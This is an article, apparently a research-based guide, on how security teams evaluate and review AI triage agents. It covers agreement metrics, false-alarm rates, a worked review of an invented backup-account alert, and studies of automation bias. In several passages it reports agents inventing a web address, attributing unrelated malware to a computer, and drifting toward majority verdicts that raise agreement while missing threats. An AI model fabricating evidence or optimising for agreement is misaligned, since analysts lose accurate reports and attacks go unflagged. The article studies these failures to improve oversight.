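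The Summarizer is told to write one or two sentences for an analyst "who has 5 seconds", with no jargon and "no hedging". This probably makes the comments more popular, but it also removes the doubts that a reviewer would want to see. The comments may also reveal personal information, because the Summarizer receives the Pattern Finder's output, which includes a "leaving soon" flag. A planned departure could end up in a team chat channel.

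After these changes, measured correctness rose to 92%. Analysts could now check the summary and close the case straight away. Elastic then added a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it.

### What the 92% measures

Elastic calculates correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the closing reason the analyst has to choose, so the 92% is the rate at which the AI and the analyst agree. The company doesn't report how many cases the figure covers or give separate rates for malicious and harmless activity.

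The new context probably did improve the agent, since it supplied facts that the logs lacked. Elastic also shows the Pattern Finder detecting that earlier AI verdicts on a rule had been too severe. But the changes also affected how analysts chose the closing reasons that Elastic measured the agent against. When the figure was 60%, analysts were ignoring the summaries, so they chose largely without the AI's help. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the AI's verdict first.

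A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose every case is either malicious or harmless, and an analyst who investigates properly is right 95% of the time, whatever the agent concluded. An analyst who doesn't investigate accepts the agent's verdict. If the agent's real accuracy is *a* and analysts accept a share *u* of verdicts unchecked, then

agreement = *u* + (1 − *u*) × [0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*)]

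An agent with 60% accuracy whose verdicts nobody accepts unchecked gets 59% agreement, close to Elastic's starting point. Several combinations then produce 92%:

| Agent's real accuracy | Verdicts accepted unchecked | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 65% | 92% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% |
| 97% | 0% | 92% |

The first row, in which the agent hasn't improved at all, is unlikely to describe Elastic, but the published figure is consistent with all four rows. Elastic also doesn't say how much of the 92% dates from before the one-click button, which made accepting a verdict even easier.

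Agreement with analysts can also rise because the agent learns which verdict is most common. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always repeated the majority verdict would agree with the analysts in 96% of those cases and miss both true positives.

Chen and colleagues found that an agent can agree with analysts more often while missing more threats. They let agents learn from 100 of the analysts' past decisions on phishing alerts, then tested them on 150 later ones. Without learning, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the analysts on 49% of the later alerts and caught 98% of those the analysts had treated as threats. With GEPA and ACE, two general methods that have a model improve its own instructions from feedback, agreement rose to 73% and 72% because the agents closed more of the harmless alerts, but the share of threats caught fell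 to 85% and 84%.

REFINE, the team's own method, rejects any set of instructions that misses even one threat in the learning set. On the later phishing alerts, it caught every threat, with 63% agreement. It also caught every threat in two other alert types, but only 81% in a fourth, suspicious programs running on a machine. These results depend on the analysts' labels being right, and Chen and colleagues say the labels reflect one company's assets and tolerance for risk rather than a universal truth.

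### How one wrong closure spreads

Elastic instructs the Pattern Finder that the analyst's chosen result and written summary "should be seen as the truth". If an analyst marks a verdict as wrong and explains why, the agents can use that explanation the next time the rule fires. But if the analyst doesn't notice a mistake, the agents can carry it into later investigations too.

Suppose a contractor's account downloads a customer list late one evening. A hurried analyst assumes this is routine reporting and closes the case without asking the contractor's manager. A week later, the account does it again. The Pattern Finder links to the earlier case and passes on the analyst's explanation. Nothing in the logs contradicts that explanation, so the Investigation Agent gives a benign verdict. The next analyst sees the verdict, backed by a precedent, and approves it.

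The 30-day limit on past cases should eventually remove the original mistake, but each repetition adds a new copy of it. If the download happens weekly, then by the sixth time the first closure has dropped out and the agent sees four newer ones, all marked benign and none investigated. The agent and the analysts have agreed every time since the first closure, so the error would raise Elastic's figure.

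The button also fills in the closure notes automatically. If those notes reach the summary field that the Pattern Finder relies on, it will treat text that no analyst wrote as an analyst's finding. Because the button tags the case, Elastic could exclude one-click closures from both the case history and the accuracy figure, or at least give them less weight.

Old decisions can mislead an agent even when they were right at the time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, analysts used to escalate an indicator of attack but can dismiss it once the company blocks it at the edge of its network. They therefore rebuild the agent's instructions from recent cases instead of adding new rules to old ones. A rebuild starts when a sampled check of automatically closed alerts finds a missed threat, or when accuracy drops significantly. The instructions stay short enough for a person to read and correct,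 at about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, compared with 18,000 to 58,000 for ACE. But using recent cases does not help if analysts have been approving the agent's mistakes.

Elastic probably already has the data for a better test. It could run the old and new agents on cases from the period when analysts ignored the summaries, using staff records from that time and only those past cases that analysts had already closed. The new agent's verdicts could not have influenced the reasons analysts gave for closing the test cases. If agreement still rose from about 60% to 92%, the new agent would be better at reproducing the analysts' independent judgement. Repeating the test with one source removed at a time would show which context helped. To find out whether the analysts were right, Elastic would also need to have people reinvestigate a sample without seeing the AI's verdict, and to plant cases with known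 attacks.

### CLUE and the fall in false alarms

*How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar system called CLUE, or "Claude Looks Up Evidence". It triages every alert before a person sees it, using Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can check Slack for planned maintenance, compare activity with normal behaviour in the data warehouse, or read the code to find out what a service does. It then labels the alert as a false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score.

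Analysts can also ask CLUE questions in ordinary language. A coordinating agent gives tasks to other agents, which run queries in parallel. An investigation takes three to four minutes and averages 25 tool calls, including nearly 11 queries. CLUE's sources are broader than Elastic's and intrude more on privacy. Anthropic says it sets boundaries on the data Claude can access, but doesn't explain how they apply to employees' messages.

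Before CLUE, roughly one in three alerts was a false positive. The rate is now 7%, and Anthropic says this means analysts spend their time on signals that matter. The company used Claude Sonnet and Opus models but doesn't give the versions.

The 7% does not measure how many attacks the system misses. Suppose analysts used to receive 900 alerts, 300 of them false. If the agent removes 255 false alerts and nothing else, analysts receive 645 alerts, of which 45, or 7%, are false. If it removes 270 false alerts and 200 real ones, analysts receive 430 alerts, of which 30, also 7%, are false.

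In Canale's simulation, adding Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after the detection system cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3 and raised the share of alerts that were real from 57% to 88%. But 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection system had caught no longer had any alert in the analysts' queue. With Gemini 4, the number was 12. The simulation covered two days and did not measure CLUE's miss rate, but it shows why a SOC can't infer that rate from its false alarms.

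The before and after figures may not cover the same alerts, because CLUE now examines weaker signals that nobody previously had time for. Some harmless alerts may also be classed as "expected behaviour" instead of "false positive", and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 7% includes them.

Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. It estimates that CLUE saved 1,870 hours of manual work in 30 days, assuming people would otherwise have done all of that work. To measure accuracy, the team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but it is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would miss and how often it misses something they would catch. The team stores a transcript of every investigation so that a reviewer can see what Claude examined.

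The team is also experimenting with running several investigation strategies in parallel and comparing the results. This may uncover evidence that a single attempt would miss, but agreement between attempts is weak proof that the verdict is correct. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that investigated each alert three times and took the majority verdict missed 54% of the attack alerts, while a simpler agent that investigated once missed 40%.

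### What tests of log access leave out

Researchers have measured the effect of access to logs more carefully than that of access to organisational records. For example, Eilertsen and colleagues at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran a web-server test with four models from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the percentage of runs for each model, first without log queries and then with them.

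| Model | Attack judged malicious | Quiet period judged malicious (false alarm) | Quiet period judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% → 94% | 0% → 1% | 14% → 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% → 81% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% → 95% | 0% → 1% | 63% → 85% |

The 0% starting point makes the models without log queries look more dangerous than they were. The paper's text says they all judged the attack benign, but its results show that Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 99% of those runs and GPT-5-mini in all of them. Only Gemma called the attack benign every time. In a SOC, an uncertain verdict would normally go to a person, whereas a benign one might close the case.

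In the experiment covered by Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, only the models with log queries could read individual log records. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of that evidence from the benefit of a step-by-step process. The article, however, describes the data as the same in both versions and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model.

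Log access was also less useful for showing that activity was harmless. GPT-5-mini requested a second round of evidence in 98 of its 100 quiet runs, but the extra evidence never resolved the uncertainty. None of the available queries covered a staff list, an asset list or a ticket system, so the study doesn't show whether such records would have helped.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a wider range of work. Its benchmark, SIABench, contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, adapted from exercises that train junior analysts. The agent uses standard security tools to examine evidence files, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of 82% of the questions per incident, with GPT-5 at 81%. Yet Claude answered every question correctly in only eight incidents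 and GPT-5 in only five, often because one early mistake made later answers wrong. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 7%.

SIABench also includes 135 network alerts, 55 malicious and 80 harmless, which the researchers gave to four of the models. GPT-5 correctly identified 52 of the malicious alerts and all the harmless ones, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 54 of the malicious alerts and 73 of the harmless ones. Both models are now over a year old, so current ones may well do better.

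These scores don't measure context gaps, because Jajodia and colleagues removed most of the organisational detail. They replaced the names of companies and users with phrases such as "an employee", cut long background descriptions, gave files neutral names and dropped questions that needed outside knowledge. This was sensible because solutions to the original exercises are online and a model might have recognised them. But an agent in a SOC often needs to know which employee is involved and what their job is.

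The researchers also assumed that all the necessary evidence was intact and accessible. They gave the agent a file of recorded traffic for each alert, so it never had to discover that a log was missing or decide which system to search. It had no asset list either. In a real company, a port scan might come from the security team's own vulnerability scanner, and the agent would need that list to recognise the scanner.

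The newer test by Tsegai and colleagues is more realistic in one respect, because the agents had to find the evidence themselves. Their redesigned agent can dismiss an alert only after it finds positive evidence of harmless activity or completes a thorough search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts. The design seems to matter more than the size of the model. On a subset of 300 alerts, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B did as well with this design as GPT-4.1, the model used in the main test. But the agents had no information about account roles, the purpose of machines, approved maintenance or change records, and Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous without such facts.

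In their data, three of the 225 attack alerts had a log line identical to one from harmless activity, apart from the time and a process number. The redesigned agent missed all three. A benchmark for context gaps could use many such pairs, with identical logs but different organisational facts, such as an approved change ticket in one case and none in the other. An agent that read only the logs could not tell the two cases apart, however good its reasoning.

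## Checking one investigation step by step

A reviewer who read only the same logs could not tell such a pair apart either. But a reviewer can go beyond the report by changing a query and running it again, opening the ticket or ringing the person who runs the server. The difficulty is knowing which checks to make when the report is fluent and probably right. One workable order is:

1. Read the alert and the key records before the verdict, and note a provisional view.
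2. Restate the agent's conclusion as a claim that could be false.
3. Trace each supporting fact to a query and a record.
4. Rerun the decisive query, checking its time range, its identifiers and whether the log was complete.
5. Mark each statement as observed, inferred or assumed.
6. Confirm organisational facts with a current record or the system's owner.
7. Look for evidence that separates the verdict from its strongest rival.
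8. Accept, amend, return or escalate the report, and write down why.

A fixed routine helped junior analysts in one small test. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial SOC on a four-stage process for analysing network alerts and tried it on ten of the SOC's junior analysts. Those who followed the process were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment. But they were investigating alerts themselves, not checking a finished report.

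### An invented case

The following case is invented. At 02:10 on a Tuesday, a service account (one that a program uses instead of a person) starts reading files in a company's finance folder. It reads 4,000 of them, and a detection rule raises an alert. The agent investigates and closes the case with this report:

> The account svc-finbackup read 4,000 finance files starting at 02:10. It belongs to the backup system and has read a similar number of files at about this hour on each of the last 30 nights. An approved change ticket covers the work. There is no evidence that data left the network. Verdict: benign, scheduled backup. Confidence: 93%.

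A busy analyst could easily accept this, because the report includes a history, a ticket and a negative finding about stolen data, and most alerts about backup accounts do come from backups.

### Forming a view first

The reviewer opens the alert and the file server's records before reading the verdict. Someone who already believes this was a backup will tend to read the records that way. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that people gave new evidence more weight when it favoured the explanation they already preferred, although they seldom misjudged which explanation it supported. Other experiments directly test whether people do better if they decide before seeing an AI's answer.

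In this case the records include the name of the computer that read the files, APP-14, which the agent's report leaves out. The reviewer writes, "Probably the backup. Why APP-14?" Writing the note takes a few seconds and makes the reviewer less likely to forget the question while reading the agent's explanation.

Next, the reviewer restates the verdict as a claim specific enough to test. For example, the label "scheduled backup" could become "The finance backup job, running on the computer where its owner put it and with a current approval, read these files and sent them only to the backup store." This claim is false if the job, the computer, the approval or the destination is wrong, so the reviewer checks each one.

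Vague verdicts also cause disagreements that have little to do with the evidence. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied analysts at a university SOC who used an AI agent on 108 real tickets. In four, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched the signature of malicious software. The agent called the activity malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got in. Both could have been right, because "malicious" can mean either that someone attempted an attack or that the attack had an effect.

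### From the sentence back to the record

For each fact that supports the verdict, the reviewer finds the query that produced it and the rows that came back. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, includes a trace from an earlier version of the university's agent that is good for practising this. The alert was about a computer that had made an encrypted connection on port 443 to an address linked to a suspected backdoor. The agent reported "repeated outbound TLS sessions" (TLS is the usual encryption for web traffic) and concluded that the computer was probably compromised.

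The trace includes one connection record from each of two log systems. One is for port 443, but the other, from about two and a half minutes earlier, is for port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic. The trace shows only part of each result, so other rows may well support the word "repeated", but a reviewer should ask to see them. The record that links the network address to a device is from about a minute after the alert, although they look hours apart, because the record's time of 14:23 is in US Eastern time and the alert's time of 19:22 is in universal time.

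Sometimes a claim has no record behind it. On one of the 108 tickets, the agent flagged a web address as suspicious although it appeared in neither the alert nor any query result. The address had the same form as those the alert described, so it did not look odd in the draft. The analyst asked where it had come from and found that the agent had invented it.

A real record can also be unrelated to the machine under investigation. On another ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. Password-stealing programs use such sites too, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one of these programs as background reading. The agent looked up the file on that page and reported the malware as though it had been found on the computer. A reviewer who checked only that the VirusTotal page existed would have passed the report, so the reviewer also has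 to check for evidence connecting the file to the computer.

Tracing cannot reveal what a report omits. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models summarise findings for managers, auditors and lawyers, which is the last stage of an investigation. The study involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Working alone, the models left out critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. A reviewer who checks every sentence should find most of the errors, but will notice an omission only if they know the records, which is another reason to read the records first. When analysts and models wrote the summaries together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. The models are at least a year old, so the error rates may have fallen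 since.

### Rerunning the decisive query

The reviewer rarely has time to rerun every query, so they pick the one whose result could most change the verdict. In the invented case, this is the search behind "each of the last 30 nights". Running it again unchanged would only return the same rows, so the reviewer checks its filters and finds that it filtered by account and hour but not by computer.

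With the computer's name added, the result shows that the reads on all 30 earlier nights came from a backup server called BKP-02. But on the night of the alert they came from APP-14, and BKP-02 read nothing. The reviewer also confirms that the file server and the backup schedule use the same time zone.

The claim about data leaving the network needs the same check. The agent searched for outgoing connections from APP-14 after 02:10 and got no rows. The reviewer searches for any record at all from that part of the network and finds that the log stopped at 01:40 for every machine there, half an hour before the first file was read. A fault seems more likely than an intruder disabling logging for one computer, but either way, nothing was recording the traffic when the files were read.

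The reviewer can now separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. The agent observed the reads, the account and the computer, and inferred from the account's name and usual activity that the reads were a backup. That inference also depends on an unstated assumption that only the backup software can use the account's password. If the password is in a script on APP-14, anyone who can open that script can log in as the backup system.

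US intelligence analysts have to meet similar requirements. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires them to identify the sources behind their judgements and the critical gaps in their information. ODNI also expects them to be aware of their own assumptions. By the same standard, a SOC report should note beside the verdict that the network log is missing, so that the next reader sees it.

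### Asking outside the logs

The reviewer opens the change ticket the agent found and sees that it was approved, but that the approval expired the previous Friday, four days before the alert. The ticket allowed the backup team to run the finance backup from a temporary computer, but it does not name the computer. An engineer may have started the work late without extending the ticket. Or somebody may have used the account for another purpose, and the agent happened to find a ticket that seemed to fit.

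The reviewer therefore messages the owner of the backup system, taking the name from the staff directory because an intruder could have supplied a contact in a log or ticket. The reviewer asks, "Which computer ran the finance backup last night, and who set it up?" because an owner who only assumed the backup was theirs could quickly say yes to "Was this your backup?" The owner does not reply at this hour.

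Reviewers often supply organisational facts from memory. In the field study, the agent marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer from outside the network. Intruders use these tunnels, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set them up too. Banstola and colleagues say none of the agent's tools could have shown how common this was.

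The analysts were probably right in most of these cases. Tunnels are common, so any particular one is likely to be harmless, but that does not show who set it up. A reviewer who closes the ticket on this basis should write "students often do this; owner not contacted", so that nobody later mistakes a reasonable assumption for a confirmed fact. The agent could also look up whether the device belongs to a student or runs the payroll.

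### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The reviewer now has to compare the agent's explanation with its strongest rival. The best-known method for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised for intelligence analysts. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that describes the method, first has a group list possible explanations, because people working alone tend to miss some and cannot choose an explanation they never considered.

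The analyst then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Taking one row at a time, the analyst rates how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst can remove evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst tests whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusion, and lists future observations that could change it.

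The backup case could look like this:

| Evidence | The usual backup | A backup moved late to APP-14 | Somebody misusing the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup account read the files | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| It read about as many as on other nights | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| The reads came from APP-14 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| BKP-02 read nothing that night | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| The approval ended four days earlier | 0 | −1 | 0 |
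| The network log has no records after 01:40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−4** | **−1** | **−1** |

The agent's verdict rested mainly on the first two rows, neither of which counts against any explanation. The next two rows count heavily against the usual backup. BKP-02's silence also counts slightly against misuse, since a thief would not need to stop the real backup. The expired approval counts slightly against a late move, so those two explanations are tied.

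The reviewer then looks for a check whose result would differ between the two remaining explanations. The backup store keeps a catalogue of what it receives. Suppose a genuine backup leaves an entry there 95% of the time, and somebody misusing the account leaves one 2% of the time. Finding an entry would multiply the odds in favour of a backup by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. Finding none would multiply the odds in favour of misuse by 0.98/0.05, or about 20. Few other checks could shift the odds this much, but only the backup team can open the catalogue.

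The scores deserve less trust than the table. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that ACH discards all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and a single −2 therefore ranks below one with a single −1 and almost no support. The method also doesn't make analysts consider how common each explanation is. Engineers who miss a deadline are far more common than thieves with a backup password, so the tie in the table does not mean that the two explanations are equally likely. The table's rows about APP-14 and BKP-02 also come close to counting one fact twice.

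### Does the method help?

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the 12 facts as independent within each tribe.

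The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average, and those who didn't were off by 21. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the two groups could easily have been chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. That difference could also have been chance.

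ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness when they used ACH, and 0.17 when they didn't. Yet the ACH users who rated the facts best were no more accurate in their final judgements. They seem to have identified the right evidence but combined it badly, as one might expect from a scoring rule that ignores half of it.

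The study by Cheikes and colleagues used messier material, giving 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, along with three possible causes. Half of the participants used ACH. The method did not significantly reduce their tendency to stick with the explanation they first favoured. Among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis, it weakened the correlation between what they already believed and how they rated new evidence (0.77 without ACH, 0.19 with it). Among experienced analysts it made no significant difference (0.18 without ACH, 0.30 with it).

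These subgroups had only five to seven people each, and the ACH users rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated it at the end. Cheikes and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Folker in which ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

This evidence gives a SOC good reason to make reviewers, especially junior ones, name a rival explanation and ask which facts would distinguish it from the verdict. It gives little reason to let the totals decide. Participants in both experiments also received all their evidence, whereas a reviewer can look for more. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes repeating the method during incident response to direct the search towards evidence that would disprove a hypothesis outright. The backup catalogue is close to this kind of evidence.

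### The corrected report

The reviewer can now accept, amend, return or escalate the report. They should accept it if every part of the restated claim holds, amend it if a part is wrong and they know the correct answer, and return it if another query by the agent could fill the gap. Here the backup team and the network engineers have the missing facts, and finance files may be leaving the company in the meantime, so the reviewer escalates.

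| | Agent's report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign: scheduled backup | Undetermined |
| Confidence | 93% | None given |
| Observed | The backup account read 4,000 finance files from 02:10, as on the last 30 nights | The account read the files from APP-14. On the last 30 nights it used BKP-02, which read nothing this time |
| Approval | Approved change ticket | The approval ended on Friday and names no computer |
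| Data leaving the network | No evidence | Unknown: the log has no records after 01:40 |
| Assumption | None stated | Only the backup software can use the account's password (not confirmed) |
| Next step | Close | Escalate to Tier 2; preserve the records on APP-14; ask the backup team to check the catalogue; find out why the network log stopped |

Under the table, the reviewer writes: "Changed from benign because the usual backup does not run from APP-14 and the approval had expired. A late move of the backup would explain this, but so would misuse of the account. The network log is missing and I cannot open the backup catalogue." The Tier 2 analyst can use this note to decide where to start, and anyone who later scores the review can see what the reviewer knew at the time.

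The reviewer does not replace the 93% with another number, since no calculation supports one. The report also does not recommend disabling the account, because that could stop the company's backups. By morning, the backup team may confirm that an engineer moved the job and forgot the ticket. The escalation would still have been correct, because nobody could have known this from the evidence available overnight.

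### Making the checks quick enough

If checking a report takes longer than investigating the alert, the SOC might as well do without the agent. In a 14-month field study of a SOC, Banstola and colleagues recorded what made analysts willing to use an agent's work. Two doctoral students took jobs there as junior analysts, learned the routine and built the agent around it. The agent runs on the university's own hardware, can read the SOC's systems but not change them, and makes the same lookups a person would. It then lays out the evidence in the format analysts already use for their own reports.

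Six experienced analysts had access to the agent for some or all of the last four months. At first, they used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The early drafts gave lookup results as text, which analysts would not accept even when it was correct. One repeated every lookup by hand. In their own reports, the analysts always attached screenshots of the pages they had consulted, so the researchers had the agent's software capture the same pages automatically. Use then rose, and over the last four weeks of the recorded period the agent worked on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other things also changed during those months, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not account for all of the increase.

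A screenshot saves the reviewer time because the language model handled only text and separate software took the picture, so the model cannot have made it up. The reviewer can see what VirusTotal displayed, but not whether the agent looked up the right thing. For the password-stealing program, a screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but irrelevant. In the backup case, a screenshot of the network search that returned nothing would have looked just as reassuring as the sentence it supported.

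Analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 final reports, or 91%. They kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Like Elastic's 92%, these figures don't measure correctness, because the analysts read the draft before deciding and nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

The records give some idea of how the analysts reviewed. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, and they asked for raw evidence six times. They mostly accepted the agent's draft with few changes or wrote their own. On 26 tickets, they deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. This was a sensible correction where the analyst knew something the agent didn't, but if the final report doesn't mention that knowledge, a later reader can't tell the correction from wishful thinking.

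Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. The three handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate of the time by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
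| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The SOC had no record of how long manual work took, so the comparison relies on what the analysts said in interviews. The times with the agent include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was, but the analysts may also have given it the tickets that suited it best. Analyst A5's figures are consistent with time saved only if most of A5's tickets were complex.

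The earlier pilot timed both methods, but on just eight tickets, which two of the researchers each worked by hand and with the agent. They reported a saving of about 40%, but the published times give a saving of 36%. The result depended heavily on which method they used first. On tickets they worked by hand first, the total fell from 64 minutes by hand to 28 with the agent. On tickets they worked with the agent first, the totals were 40 minutes with the agent and 42 by hand, because they already knew the case when they worked it by hand. On first attempts alone, the average per ticket was about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent.

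## Why reviewers accept wrong verdicts and what reduces it

A reviewer may know all of these checks and still skip them, because the agent has already given an answer and its answers are usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts its output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Over-reliance was also a central concern for the SOC practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

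### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the bias. A person makes a commission error by adopting wrong advice without examining it, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. In the invented backup case, a reviewer who accepted the label "scheduled backup" would make a commission error, and one who never noticed APP-14, the computer that the agent's report left out, would make an omission error. A wrong benign verdict can lead to both, because it gives the reviewer a wrong answer and nothing suspicious to look at.

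Experiments in radiology have measured both forms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. In another experiment, ten readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a product in use would make (12 of 40 suggestions in the first), so they show that experts are susceptible to these errors but not how often experts are misled in a clinic.

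People also defer to each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), however, four radiologists who checked mammograms already marked by an AI or another radiologist were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading by the AI as one by a colleague, mostly by removing the AI's false alarms. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader caught it in only 20 of 52 readings.

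Half the time, Sossavi and colleagues told the second reader whether the first was a person or an AI. Disclosing this raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Labelling an agent's report as the work of an AI is therefore an easy precaution, though nobody in these studies tried it in a SOC.

### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

The best evidence on security analysts comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. It sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 analysts from outside the company each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the email, its links and its attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

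- **Control (52 analysts)** saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts)** saw the emails that the agent had called malicious first. The agent's verdict appeared on the screen, and a file gave its reasons.
- **Blind (59 analysts)** saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or reasons, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

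The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To create a wrong benign verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached reasons from a similar but harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the reasons the agent had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono made sure nothing in the reasons obviously conflicted with the email.

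Each analyst reviewed the agent's verdicts on 25 emails. Of these, 19 benign and four malicious verdicts were correct, and one of each was wrong. The Aware group knew from the instructions that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

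The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Agent's verdict | The email was really | Wrong answers, Control | Wrong answers, Aware | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Malicious (planted error) | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
| Benign | Harmless | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
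| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |

Analysts who saw a benign verdict were much more likely to call the email benign, whether or not it was. This made them more accurate on harmless emails and less accurate on attacks. The first row corresponds to about 26 of 56 analysts in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the Control group. Since each analyst judged only one such email, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 46 percentage points.

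For wrong malicious verdicts, the difference between the Aware and Control groups was not significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the Control group. But with one planted email per analyst, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration. About half of each group got these harmless emails wrong, so the extra time did not make the Aware group good at spotting the agent's false alarms.

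A similar pattern appears in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied. Their published counts imply that analysts kept the agent's verdict on all 38 tickets it had called benign, but lowered its verdict on 8 of the 30 it had called malicious. All 38 benign verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody reinvestigated those tickets to check.

In a much smaller study, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students, about half of whom could use a language model. Only 18% of those without a model recognised a particular message as legitimate, compared with 88% of those with one. But on a hard question about matching defences to threats, the students with a model gave inconsistent answers and often chose the wrong defence. The groups were too small to prove much, but the results suggest that AI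 can reduce false alarms while misleading people on other tasks.

### What this would mean for 1,000 benign verdicts

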